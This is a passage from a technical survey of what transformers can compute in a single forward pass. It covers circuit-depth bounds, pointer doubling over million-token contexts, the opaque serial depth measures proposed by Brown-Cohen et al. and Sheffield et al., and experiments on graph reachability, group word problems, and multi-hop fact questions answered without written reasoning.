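*What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* raises this objection and replies that the maximum context length keeps growing. Its 2023 example was GPT-4 Turbo, which accepts 128,000 tokens, and many current models accept 1,048,576. But any existing model has a fixed maximum, so the reply doesn't answer the objection for that model.

### Depth against size

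A better reply is that the list is too long for any network to store. With 100 points there are 2^10,000 graphs, a number with more than 3,000 digits. At a fixed length, the useful question is how large a shallow formula or circuit has to be.

For parity, Håstad's bound answers this. A circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with depth d needs about 2^(c·n^(1/(d−1))) gates to compute the parity of n bits, for some constant c. For a million bits, the exponent shrinks quickly as the depth grows:

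| Depth | n^(1/(d−1)) for a million bits |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000,000 |
| 3 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 100 |
| 7 | 10 |
| 21 | 2 |

The bound requires a parity circuit to be impossibly large at depth two or three, but it rules out nothing at depth 21. The same trade-off applies to following a path. In the two-row graph that turns parity into reachability, each possible connection depends on a single input bit, so any reachability circuit for that graph is also a parity circuit of the same depth. The midpoint formulas also need about 20 levels to cover a million steps.

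However, this covers only transformers that translate into AND-OR circuits, such as those with unique hard attention. For circuits with majority gates, which accurate averaging requires, the known size bounds are too weak. Assuming that TC0 differs from NC1 doesn't help, because that conjecture could be true even if small circuits of depth 50 solved the S5 word problem at every length up to a million.

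### A million tokens

A context of 1,048,576 (2^20) tokens holds a chain of at most 2^20 points at one token per point, and pointer doubling can follow that chain in 20 rounds. If the chain is written as a list like "4→2, 0→3", each connection takes at least four tokens, so at most 2^18 connections fit and 18 rounds are enough.

The number of layers per round depends on the task. This table applies the constructions of Sanford and colleagues and of Merrill and Sabharwal to 2^20 elements. The last row extends the line Merrill and Sabharwal fitted to their trained models, which had at most 24 layers.

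| Task | Layers | For 2^20 elements | Blank tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-hop induction | ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 | 22 | none |
| Directed reachability among n points | 2⌈log₂ n⌉ + 18 | 58 | about n³, or 10^18 |
| S5 word problem, new weights in each round | 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 | 85 | none |
| S5 word problem, looped | 8⌈log₂ n⌉ + 9 | 169 | none |
| A5 word problem, trained models | 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8 | 80 | none |

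Current models have about this many layers. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists 61 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 78 for Tencent's Hy4 and 93 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, all with a context of about a million tokens. GLM-5.4 runs 28 of its 78 layers twice, so a token passes through 106 layers. So depth alone need not stop any of these models from following a chain of hops across its whole context.

But pointer doubling needs layers that can look up a token anywhere in the context, and many layers in current models can't. The model card *Kimi K3* reports that 69 of the 93 layers in the model from which Moonshot made K3.1 Pro use a form of linear attention, which compresses earlier tokens into a summary of fixed size. That leaves 24 layers for long-range lookups, just above the 22 in the table. Raschka lists 62 layers for Meta's October 2026 model, of which 46 see only a window of nearby tokens. Doubling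 over the other 16 covers 2^16 = 65,536 steps. A July model from Thinking Machines Lab has only 11 layers capable of long-range lookups among its 66, enough for 2,048 steps. GLM-5.4's second pass reuses the distant tokens it selected in the first, so the loop adds depth but no new long-range lookups. DeepSeek's V4 models merge the stored entries of neighbouring tokens to save memory (DeepSeek, 2026), and an exact lookup would have to work despite this compression.

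For reachability in a general directed graph, context length becomes the limit before depth does. The construction uses n² + n³ tokens for n points, so a million-token context fits at most 101 points, and 32 layers are enough for a graph of that size. A text-generating model needs a separate block of tokens for each layer to compensate for masking, which lowers the limit to 32 points.

These limits apply to one construction, which stores very little in each token. Real vectors are much wider. A full table of which of 100,000 points reach which others takes 10^10 bits. At 16 bits per number, a million vectors of width 7,168, the width of Kimi K3, hold about ten times that. But attention would also have to combine the table's rows in every round. A model can avoid the table by extending paths from s one step at a time. This needs no blank tokens if attention is unmasked, but it takes about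 one layer per step, so 93 layers cover paths of about 93 steps.

No known method for alternating reachability resembles doubling. A prompt of a million tokens can describe a game with 50,000 points and two exits from most of them. The natural rule may need 50,000 rounds to find all the points from which Reacher wins. A model that could look four moves ahead in every layer would still need 12,500 layers. Moving from GPT-4 Turbo's context to a million tokens adds only three rounds of doubling for an ordinary chain, but it makes the largest possible game about eight times as long.

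Nobody has proved that such games need that many rounds. The argument against a single forward pass is that every known method needs either far more layers or, like a table of all games, an impossible amount of space.

### Serial depth of particular models

The number of layers is a crude measure of how much a model can compute in sequence, because designers don't all mean the same thing by a layer. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a more precise measure. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of simple operations, each on one or two numbers, that doesn't pass through something a person can interpret, such as a written token. For an ordinary transformer that reasons in text, this is the depth of one forward pass, however long its chain of thought.

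Adding up k numbers takes a depth of about log₂ k, because one can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output:

- The first hidden layer has depth 2, for a multiplication and an activation function.
- The second has depth 4, for a multiplication, two rounds of addition and an activation function.
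- The output has depth 3, for a multiplication and two rounds of addition.

Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, has a calculated circuit depth of at most 11,322 + 20 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens in the context. At the model's maximum context length, this is 11,662. The figure is an upper bound because finding the shallowest possible circuit is generally intractable.

The objection about listing cases applies here too, since a lookup table can replace any computation on n inputs with a circuit of depth about n. Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude such tables by requiring circuit size to be polynomial in the number of parameters. But "polynomial" describes how size grows, so it has no clear meaning for a single model. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, therefore set a fixed limit of 10^26 gates, each of which can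 combine two 32-bit values in any way. Within that limit, a table can handle any query on inputs of about 150 bits, enough for the connections among 12 points. The limit is generous because, as they note, complexity theorists doubt that a moderate increase in size can reduce depth much in general.

They also define more strictly which steps count as interpretable. The model must have learned the meaning of its tokens from text or other human-readable data, and its developers must not have added new symbols or trained it to encode some other kind of data in the tokens. The chain of thought may still become garbled during later training without changing the measured depth.

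For a standard transformer with L layers, width d and a context of S tokens, Sheffield and colleagues estimate the depth as

L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17).

With 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and a million tokens, this is 80 × (52 + 20 + 17) = 7,120. In a more detailed calculation for Gemma 3 1B, Sheffield and colleagues count 73 steps for each of the 22 layers with a short attention window, 79 for each of the four that cover the whole context, and 32 for choosing the output token, for a total of 1,954. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' bound for the same model is 4,490, mainly because their gates are more restricted. None of the open-weight models that reason in text has a depth above 17,000 by Sheffield and colleagues' measure.

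A circuit for reachability among 2^17 points fits easily within these figures. Each of its 17 rounds of squaring takes one step to join two halves of a path and 17 steps to check whether any midpoint works, for a total depth of 306. The circuit needs fewer than 10^17 gates. Applying the rule directly in the 50,000-round game takes at least 50,000 steps, about three times the depth of the deepest open model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the similar example of planning in Markov decision processes, where an agent chooses actions with uncertain results. Complexity theorists believe low-depth circuits cannot solve this problem in general.

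However, most of a model's serial depth is taken up by adding long lists of numbers, and an 80-layer transformer with a depth of 7,120 still moves information between tokens only 80 times. The total can also be misleading. In every layer, DeepSeek-V4-Pro twice rescales the rows and columns of a small table of 16 numbers, with 20 repetitions each time. This adds about 12,200 to the total over 61 layers, although the operation has no learned parameters and could hardly carry out any reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues consider this a flaw in their measure. Without these steps, the longest remaining path is 25% shorter.

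Figures from different tools aren't comparable either. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) uses Brown-Cohen and colleagues' automatic calculator, which misses many shortcuts, and reports a bound of 21,235 for a version of Gemma 4 with only 30 layers. For DiffusionGemma, a related model that revises a whole block of text in up to 48 steps, the figure is 23,571 if the text after each step is treated as interpretable, and roughly 48 times as large if not.

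The measure is most useful for comparing architectures, because opaque recurrence can greatly increase depth. A model that feeds its internal vectors back into itself for 1,000 steps, without writing tokens, has 1,000 times the depth of one pass. The depth of standard transformers grows slowly by comparison. Sheffield and colleagues estimate from past trends that it increases by about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years. OpenAI doesn't publish the depth of its models, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, announced that the computation in its current frontier models, including Astra, is less than twice as deep as in GPT-4. Even after several doublings, one pass would still fall far short of 50,000 rounds.

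### One network for every length

Some theorems concern a single transformer that handles every input length, while others allow a different transformer for each length. *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) defines such families of transformers, and what it means for a family to be uniform, in the same way as for circuits.

The choice affects which limits are proven. Merrill and Sabharwal's unconditional example, the permanent of a matrix, relies on uniformity, so the proof would no longer apply if the weights could be arbitrary at each length. The limits for hard attention would remain, because Håstad's bound doesn't need uniformity. For looped transformers, the difference largely disappears. According to *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, a model that loops at least about log n times stays within the most strictly uniform circuits of the same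 depth, even if a machine with logarithmic memory generates its weights.

A deployed model lies between the two cases. It uses the same weights for every length up to its maximum, and its developers may train a new model when they extend the context. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) describes this situation more closely, using one transformer for all lengths up to N. For a class of queries that an idealised transformer can express, the number of layers and heads stays the same as N grows, while the width may grow in proportion to N. At fixed precision, the width generally has to grow because the model has to distinguish more positions.

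*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) treats which assumption is more realistic as an ill-defined question, since nobody has scaled inputs to arbitrary lengths. For a particular model, the number of layers and the width matter more than which assumption is made.

### Hard inputs and typical ones

A proof that a transformer can't decide a query shows that it gets at least one input wrong, and that input may be very unusual. In a random graph with 50,000 points and two outgoing edges per point, most points reachable from s are only about 16 steps away, so a method that extends paths one step per layer would find most of them. The same method fails on a single long chain. High accuracy on random graphs is therefore compatible with the limits on reachability.

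The word problem of A5 is hard on random inputs as well, unless TC0 circuits can solve it in general. One can disguise any sequence as a random one. For three elements x₁, x₂ and x₃, choose random elements r₁, r₂ and r₃ and use the sequence

x₁r₁, r₁⁻¹x₂r₂, r₂⁻¹x₃r₃.

Each r before the last cancels with its inverse, so the product is x₁x₂x₃r₃, and multiplying by the inverse of r₃ recovers the original answer. The disguised sequence is uniformly random, whatever the original was. If a shallow circuit is right on 99% of random sequences, running it on many disguised copies of any sequence and taking the most common recovered answer gives the right result with very high probability. The copies run in parallel, so the extra depth is constant.

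In work by He and colleagues, a task's ceiling is the best average accuracy that shallow circuits can reach across its inputs. Using a result by Miles and Viola, they put the ceiling for A5 at 1 in 60, the accuracy of guessing. This holds only for long enough sequences, and the required length depends on the circuit's depth and size. A larger model can therefore score well above 1 in 60 on sequences of moderate length. For most practical tasks, such as competition mathematics, nobody knows the ceiling.

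Training may also fail to find suitable weights even where they exist. Altabaa and colleagues found that predictions that a task is hard hold up much better than predictions that it is easy, which often rely on weights constructed by hand. But a model can fail as predicted for a different reason than the theory gives. Their small transformers failed to fit even the training data for parity, which suggests that training had trouble finding suitable weights, not that none exist.

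## Experiments on small transformers trained for the task

Researchers who train small transformers from scratch on a single task can choose the number of layers, the training data and the input lengths. Two large studies from autumn 2026 used such models to test whether transformers fail where the theories predict.

### Seven theories, nineteen tasks

Altabaa and colleagues turned seven theories into lists of "easy" and "hard" tasks and checked the lists against experiments. Five of the theories also appear in the theorems: star-free languages, AC0, TC0, C-RASP and massively parallel computation. The sixth, BAPO, is the limit on summary bits that Tomlinson and colleagues used. The seventh, sensitivity, is the only one about what training can find. The 19 tasks range from checking whether a string contains a 1 to deciding reachability.

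Each task went through up to three tests:

1. A masked transformer with four layers and a width of 256 trained on inputs of one size n, between 8 and 256, and then faced new inputs of the same size. The number of training examples ranged from 256 to 65,536.
2. Transformers trained on sizes 8 to 32 and then faced sizes up to 256. This test covered 27 combinations of model size and position encoding.
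3. Five pretrained language models answered without written reasoning, at sizes up to 128.

The score is (a − b)/(1 − b), where a is the accuracy and b is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. On a balanced yes/no question, 95% accuracy gives a score of 90%, the threshold for success. Altabaa and colleagues counted a task as easy if at least one model reached the threshold at the largest size. In the second test, that model also had to succeed at every smaller size.

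The table gives the number of tasks on which each theory matched the outcome. Sensitivity makes no prediction for many of the tasks. The last row is a baseline that always predicts failure.

| Theory | Same size (19 tasks) | Longer inputs (16 tasks) | Pretrained models (17 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| AC0 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| TC0 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| C-RASP | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| Massively parallel computation | 10 | 8 | 4 |
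| BAPO | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Sensitivity | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| Always failure | 11 | 10 | 15 |

For the pretrained models, always predicting failure is more accurate than using any of the theories. C-RASP and the star-free languages do well partly because they are strict and the models failed most tasks. TC0 does badly because it is only an upper bound. Under TC0, only directed and undirected graph reachability count as hard, but the small models failed eleven tasks in the first test.

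### Reachability and simpler lookups

For the reachability tasks, Altabaa and colleagues drew random graphs with n points and n connections, listed the connections, and asked about one pair of points. These tasks are hard under six of the theories. The hardness is proved for star-free, AC0 and BAPO, but depends on conjectures for the other three. For example, the TC0 prediction for directed graphs assumes that L differs from NL. The small models failed at every size, and no pretrained model passed.

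However, the small models already failed on graphs with eight points. The longest possible path in such a graph has seven steps, which three rounds of doubling can cover, so a limit on fixed depth is unlikely to be the reason they failed.

Results on a simpler task with the same graphs support this doubt. In edge existence, the model only has to decide whether a connection leads directly from s to t, which the formula E(s,t) expresses without quantifiers. The small models failed at this too. Altabaa and colleagues then put the question before the list and labelled each connection during training as matching the question or not. The same architecture now succeeded at every size except 128, where its best run scored 87%. Because they made both changes at once, we can't tell which one mattered, but four layers can clearly do the lookup.

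Results were similar for k-hop induction, which requires following a chain of lookups. The models learned one hop at every size and two hops only for strings of eight symbols, and they never learned three. They had four layers, while Sanford and colleagues' construction needs only three layers for two or three hops. The models learned binary addition only for short numbers, although Immerman's carry formula handles it with two nested quantifiers. Accuracy on addition varied widely between runs and improved with more data, which suggests a problem with training.

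First-order formulas with order and arithmetic can define six of the eleven tasks that the small transformers failed in the first test. A small transformer's failure on a task is therefore poor evidence that the task needs iteration.

The pretrained models showed a cleaner contrast between edge existence and reachability. They were GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all older than today's leading models. Without reasoning, at least one of them passed edge existence on graphs with 128 points and none passed reachability, although the prompts listed the connections in the same way. GPT-5 passed reachability at that size when Altabaa and colleagues turned its reasoning on. A limit on iteration would produce this pattern, but the models without reasoning also failed two tasks that don't require iteration, naming the symbol at a given position in a list and making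 a single hop. The only tasks they passed were edge existence and checking whether all bits are 1.

### Learning to search a graph

Small transformers can learn reachability if the training graphs are suitable. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, trained two-layer transformers to predict whether a path joins each pair of points in random undirected graphs with 20 points. The models were almost perfect on new random graphs, but when a graph consisted of two separate chains of ten points, they almost never classified every pair correctly.

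Depth was not the obstacle, because Ye and colleagues prove that a simplified transformer with L layers can handle distances of up to 3^L steps. Two layers can therefore handle nine steps, the distance between the ends of a ten-point chain. Each layer triples the distance. Suppose the vector at each point records all points within r steps. Point i attends to every point j whose recorded set overlaps with its own, and j can be up to 2r steps away. Point i then copies j's set, which extends up to r steps further. The input covers one step, so successive layers reach 3, 9, 27 and so on. The vectors have entries for every point, so the width grows with the graph. Any such model whose weights can't be negative fails on some graph with a distance of 3^L + 1.

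The trained models had instead learned to predict a path whenever both points had many connections. They did so because many of the random training graphs contained distances too long for the model to handle, and on those graphs guessing this way worked better than the correct method. When Ye and colleagues trained only on graphs with distances the model could handle, both the simplified and the standard transformers learned the correct method.

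An earlier paper, *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), also found that transformers learn to search only with the right training distribution. Its analysis of trained models revealed a method much like squaring. The vector for each point stores a set of reachable points, and the layers merge these sets, so the distance covered grows exponentially with the number of layers. But the task became harder to learn as the graphs grew, and larger models didn't help. Models that could write intermediate steps still struggled on larger graphs.

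More recently, *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) proved that two-layer transformers can learn depth-first search from suitable written examples and apply it to unseen graphs. Depth-first search follows one path to a dead end and then backs up. The transformers rely on a chain of thought to do this, so the result doesn't remove the limit on a single pass.

### From short inputs to long ones

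A theorem about a single transformer for all input lengths is best tested on inputs longer than those in training. In Altabaa and colleagues' second test, transformers trained on sizes up to 32 succeeded at sizes up to 256 on six of the 16 tasks. Success often depended on the position encoding, and no single position encoding was best for every task. One-hop induction succeeded in five of the 27 combinations. Matching brackets of one type, nested to any depth, succeeded in only one combination, which used no position encodings, and in only one of its five runs. Two-hop induction, edge existence with labels only on the final answer, and reachability failed in all 27.

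*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) proves when success on short strings guarantees success on long ones. It studies the fixed-precision transformers that Li and Cotterell matched with automata that never return to a state they have left. Another automaton of this type can compare two such transformers, stopping in a special state as soon as their outputs differ. It can change state only a limited number of times, C. If any string leads to the special state, some string of at most C symbols does too, because symbols that don't change the state can be left out. Two transformers that agree on all strings up to length C therefore agree on every string.

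Training usually covers only a random sample of strings, in which case making the strings longer helps far more than adding more of them. With a two-letter alphabet and C = 20, guaranteeing a given accuracy takes about a million times as many strings if they have up to 20 letters as if they are very long, but less than twice as many if they have up to 40 letters. But these transformers provably cannot compute parity or reachability. For transformers with logarithmic or unlimited precision, Henry and colleagues note that such length bounds are uncomputable in the worst case, so success at one length need not be strong evidence of success at the next.

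### Sensitive functions

The main rival explanation for the failures is that some functions are hard to learn, even when a transformer can express them. The average sensitivity of a yes/no function on strings of n bits is the number of bits that would change the answer if flipped, averaged over all strings. It is n for parity, since every flip changes the answer, but grows only as the square root of n for majority, because a flip changes the answer only when the numbers of 0s and 1s are nearly equal. For 101 bits, the average sensitivity is 101 for parity and about 8 for majority.

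Altabaa and colleagues recount a 2024 argument by Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin. If a transformer computes a very sensitive function, small changes to its weights also change its answers a great deal. Good weight settings are therefore isolated among bad ones, and gradual training is unlikely to reach them. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) describes earlier work that found the same difficulty with hand-built weights for parity, where the error oscillated strongly as the researchers varied some of the key weights. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) suggests that a rugged error landscape may keep training from reaching the best weights even when a model is large enough to compute parity.

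The small models' results on parity fit this account well. With strings of only eight bits and 65,536 training examples, five runs scored between 49.7% and 59.1% on their own training examples. Only 256 such strings exist, so a small lookup table would have been enough. AC0 and C-RASP also predict failure on parity, but only for long strings, so they cannot explain a failure on eight bits.

*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that a transformer with random weights almost surely fails at parity on all sufficiently long inputs. This is because almost every transformer has some long inputs on which flipping any single bit leaves its answer unchanged, whereas flipping a bit always changes parity. But the same argument rules out the function that returns one chosen bit, and in the paper's experiments transformers reliably learn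 to recognise strings by their first bit at moderate lengths. So the theorem may only matter for inputs longer than those in the experiments.

Sensitivity explains the other failures less well. Altabaa and colleagues' models also failed to learn the parity of two bits whose positions are given in the input, even though this function has low sensitivity. The theory makes no prediction for graphs, but sensitivity might still matter there. If a single chain of 100 points joins s to t, removing any of its 99 connections changes the answer, while in a dense graph hardly any single connection matters. The inputs that need the most iteration can therefore also be the most sensitive, which makes the two explanations hard to separate on graphs.

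### Word problems of four groups

Word problems of groups separate them better. In any group, replacing one element of a sequence with a different one changes the product, so all these problems are as sensitive as parity. He and colleagues trained transformers with two, four or eight layers and a width of 512 on four groups. For each group, they worked out the highest accuracy shallow circuits can reach on long random sequences. The last column below gives the approximate accuracy of four-layer models on sequences of 128 elements, without a chain of thought.

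| Group | Guessing | Ceiling | Ceiling assumes TC0 ≠ NC1 | Trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z60 (addition modulo 60) | 1/60 | 1 | no | 1 |
| A4 × Z5 (solvable, not commutative) | 1/60 | 1 | no | 1/4 |
| S5 | 1/120 | 1/60 | yes | 1/60 |
| A5 | 1/60 | 1/60 | yes | 1/60 |

For S5, a circuit can count the odd rearrangements to tell whether the product is odd or even. This leaves 60 candidates, so a random guess among them is right one time in 60. The proof that no shallow circuit does better on S5 or A5 uses a slightly stronger version of the conjecture, in which every circuit family fails at all sufficiently large lengths. He and colleagues also give a ceiling that needs no conjecture, which is one half for parity at constant precision, where shallow circuits cannot count.

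The models learned Z60 but not A5, although the two groups have the same number of elements, their products are equally sensitive, and the training was the same, so sensitivity alone cannot explain the difference. But the limits of TC0 circuits don't explain the failure on A4 × Z5, which such circuits can solve completely. There, the models computed only the part of the product that doesn't depend on the order and then guessed among the four remaining candidates. Training succeeded only on the commutative group, whereas the theoretical limit separates solvable groups from nonsolvable ones. The result for A5 is what the conjecture predicts, but the models would probably have failed to learn A5 even if a shallow method existed.

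Such shallow methods are called shortcuts. Altabaa and colleagues credit Bingbin Liu and others with showing in 2023 how shallow transformers can use shortcuts to simulate automata without going through the states one by one. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* recounts a case in which a transformer learned parity by using the small network that follows attention to memorise the odd-or-even pattern. The A4 × Z5 experiment shows that training can fail to find a shortcut that exists.

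The training signal also affected how much the models learned. The models in the table were trained with the correct running product as a target at every position. When the only target was the final answer, models stayed at guessing level even for products of eight elements of Z60. For parity, 15 of 18 runs with running targets reached at least 99.7% accuracy, at lengths up to 256. With only the final answer as a target, accuracy was 66% for eight bits and 50% for longer strings. Even a maximally sensitive function like parity can therefore be easy to learn if the training data include the intermediate results.

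The best evidence that depth limits these models comes from varying the number of layers. On A5, accuracy without chain of thought collapsed at 16 elements with two layers and at 64 with four, while eight layers still reached 88.6% at 64. He et al. also measured how far into a sequence a model's running products stayed at least 90% accurate. Two layers reached about position 8 and four layers about position 30, regardless of sequence length. Eight layers reached about position 110, but the comparison ended at 128 elements, so this may not be their limit. It is also well above the 31 elements that Merrill and Sabharwal's fitted line gives for eight layers at a stricter threshold of 95%. The length a model can handle depends on its training as well as its number of layers.

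### Erasing the chain

He and colleagues also trained models to write out every running product before answering. These models were 100% accurate on A5 for sequences of up to 128 elements. When filler, random tokens or a fixed template replaced the written products, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing. The same happened in models trained further with reinforcement learning.

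This matches the ceiling for A5, but accuracy also fell to guessing level on Z60 and A4 × Z5, where the ceiling is 1. A model that has learned to read its answer from the chain fails without it, even if another model could do the task in one pass. The fall shows that these models depended on their chains. If the conjecture holds, the ceiling also implies that no other training could have prevented the fall for long enough sequences in A5.

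The results on open-weight reasoning models have the same weakness. He et al. gave A5 problems to four Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, describing the elements as rotations of an object and including the parts of the multiplication table they needed. With up to 2,048 tokens for a chain of thought, the largest model got 62% right for four rotations, 29% for eight and 4% for sixteen. With filler in place of the chain, no model exceeded 3% at any length. But four rotations need only two rounds of pairwise multiplication, and replacing the chain with filler reduced accuracy just as much for the two solvable groups. He et al. report that they had wrongly expected almost no drop for those groups.

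He and colleagues also erased chains on competition mathematics, where the ceiling is unknown. On MATH-500, replacing the chain with filler lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-32B and three distilled DeepSeek models by 52 to 60 percentage points. On the 2024 AIME, which is harder, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points. Shuffling the chain's sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, while shuffling its tokens lowered accuracy about as much as erasing the chain. A chain can therefore be essential even when its sentences are out of order, probably because one of them already states the answer. When He and colleagues kept only the first half of each Qwen3-32B chain on the 2024 AIME, the model solved 33% of the problems, and 38% of those halves already contained the correct answer.

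## Large language models answering without written reasoning

Deployed language models normally write out their reasoning, so researchers have to prevent this to measure what a model can compute in one pass. They usually switch off the model's reasoning mode, end the prompt with "Answer:" and count a reply as wrong if it starts with anything other than the answer. An answer of several tokens still takes several passes, but it leaves no room for written intermediate results.

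### Chains of facts

The question "Which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died?" takes two lookups, or hops, to answer. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, built a dataset of such questions from facts that language models already know. The answer to one three-hop question is the state flower of the US state whose number in order of joining the union equals the age at which Pushkin died. Pushkin died at 37, the 37th state was Nebraska, and its flower is goldenrod.

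With the numbers from 1 to 300 placed as filler between the question and the answer, Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop questions right, and Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%. Without filler, Gemini got 46% and 18%, and Opus 4 got 17% and 5%. GPT-4, released in 2023, got only 9.7% and 3.9%. On four-hop questions, every model was at or near the level of guessing.

Guessing can't explain the two-hop results, because always giving the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time. A model might instead have memorised a link between the start of a question and its answer. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025) guard against this in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* by excluding questions whose start and answer may have appeared together in the training data. Greenblatt combines facts so unrelated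 that such a link is unlikely. Missing knowledge doesn't explain the errors models make without written reasoning, since Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the single lookups right, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason first.

The Gemini figures are less certain because Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off. Greenblatt wrote the start of the model's answer and counted any reply that came with reasoning as wrong. He thinks there is a bit less than a 10% chance that hidden reasoning greatly inflated the results.

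Progress has been fast but uneven. Opus 4.5 did worse on these questions than the older Opus 4. In January 2023, Leo Gao predicted that language models would continue to struggle to combine facts without written steps. As a test, he asked whether a model could, by 2026, add the atomic number of uranium to the age at which Euler died. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both gave the right answer, 168, in all 128 attempts.

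On a larger set of such sums, Gemini got 89% right and Opus 4.5 got 86%. When they had to name the element whose atomic number equals the sum, their accuracy fell to 36% and 7%. A model can look up the two facts in parallel, but it must add them before it can look up the element. The drop is consistent with a limit on sequential steps, although further experiments suggest that the number of steps doesn't fully explain it.

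### Facts from memory and facts from a table

In one of these experiments, Greenblatt put the facts into the prompt as tables, one for each hop, listing all possible entries. When the prompt repeated the tables and the question, Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly, and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. It had failed at four-hop questions when it had to recall the facts from memory. Both versions require four lookups in sequence, so the model has enough layers for four hops, unless recalling a fact takes many more layers than finding it in a table.

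Which layers store a fact may also matter. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) describes work by Eden Biran and others, who found that models work out the intermediate fact in early layers and use it to find the next fact in later ones. Copying a vector from a late layer back into an earlier one corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers. A model can thus fail because it finds the intermediate fact after the layers that store the next fact have run. Adding layers or storing the same facts in different layers might help.

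How a model learned its facts also affects whether it can combine them. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and other models on invented facts, which rules out memorised answers. The models could combine an invented fact with a real one, but not two invented facts. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly reports that models combine facts reliably when the second hop resembles the training data, and fail when it doesn't, even if they know both facts. All these questions require two hops through the same layers, so the number of layers can't explain why models answer some and fail on others. The 2026 paper suggests looping the layers, which would make facts stored in one layer available again later in the pass.

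### Paths through a star

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) avoid the need for stored facts by asking models to find a path in a graph. Several branches of equal length lead out from a central point. The model receives the connections in random order, along with the central point and the endpoint of one branch, and must name the first point on that branch. Every branch looks the same near the centre, so the model has to trace the whole branch to do better than guessing.

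The table gives the average scores of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 on graphs with 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches. A score of 0 is equivalent to guessing, and 100 is perfect. "With examples" means the prompt included solved graphs.

| Steps | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, with examples | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68 | 93 | 96 | 99 |
| 4 | 22 | 44 | 86 | 99 |
| 5 | 1 | 7 | 46 | 82 |
| 6 | −2 | −3 | 19 | 63 |

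Xu and colleagues credit a model with a given number of steps if, for at least one number of branches, guessing would match its score less than once in 100,000 tries. By this standard, GPT-4o manages four steps without examples, and GPT-5.4 manages five, or seven with examples. The difference without examples is only one step, although GPT-4o scores 22 on four-step graphs and GPT-5.4 scores 86. The step count depends on the strict threshold and the small sample of 100 graphs per setting, which is why GPT-5.4's average of 19 at six steps without examples did not count.

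Developers of closed models don't disclose the number of layers, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement comes from extra depth.

Seven steps are also far fewer than the theory allows. Pointer doubling covers them in three rounds, and even a method that takes one step per layer needs only about seven layers. Xu and colleagues trained small transformers on the same task and found that models with eight layers could learn three steps, but models with 16 or 32 layers could not learn four.

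The best evidence that training causes this ceiling comes from fine-tuning GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B on the task. Both models could learn graphs with up to five steps. Models trained directly on graphs with six, seven or eight steps never did better than chance, but models trained on five-step graphs scored above chance on graphs with up to eight. The models therefore had enough layers to do better than chance on eight-step graphs, but training on those graphs did not teach them how.

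A likely reason is that these models got credit only for the final answer, so a method that followed half the path got no credit. Xu and colleagues point out that *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* mixed short and long paths in training, and its small transformers handled at least 15 steps almost perfectly. Models that Xu and colleagues trained to write out the path solved 20-step graphs after only 20 training updates.

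### Mathematics without working

Well-known competition problems are a poor test of how well a model does mathematics in a single pass. Greenblatt found that Opus 4.5 could answer 80% to 90% of the problems in several standard sets immediately, and that its accuracy depended little on their difficulty. Many of the answers were probably in its training data. He therefore assembled 907 mostly easy problems, largely from American middle-school contests and little-known Hungarian ones. Accuracy on these fell with difficulty, as expected if the model is solving the problems.

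Opus 4.5 got 45% of the problems right without written steps, and about 91% when it could reason first. With the question repeated five times, it solved about half the problems that would take a good high-school contestant three to four minutes. These times are Opus 4.5's own estimates, so they are a rough measure of difficulty. They also don't measure sequential depth, because a problem that takes a person four minutes may contain many calculations that a model can do in parallel.

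### Benchmarks sorted by serial depth

Kurtulush tried to measure how depth affects performance on standard benchmarks by assigning each benchmark to a complexity class. Three open-weight models with 28, 32 and 64 layers answered up to 800 questions per benchmark, once directly and once with up to 2,048 tokens of written reasoning. Direct answers were limited to 32 tokens on most benchmarks, 64 on MATH and 256 on HumanEval.

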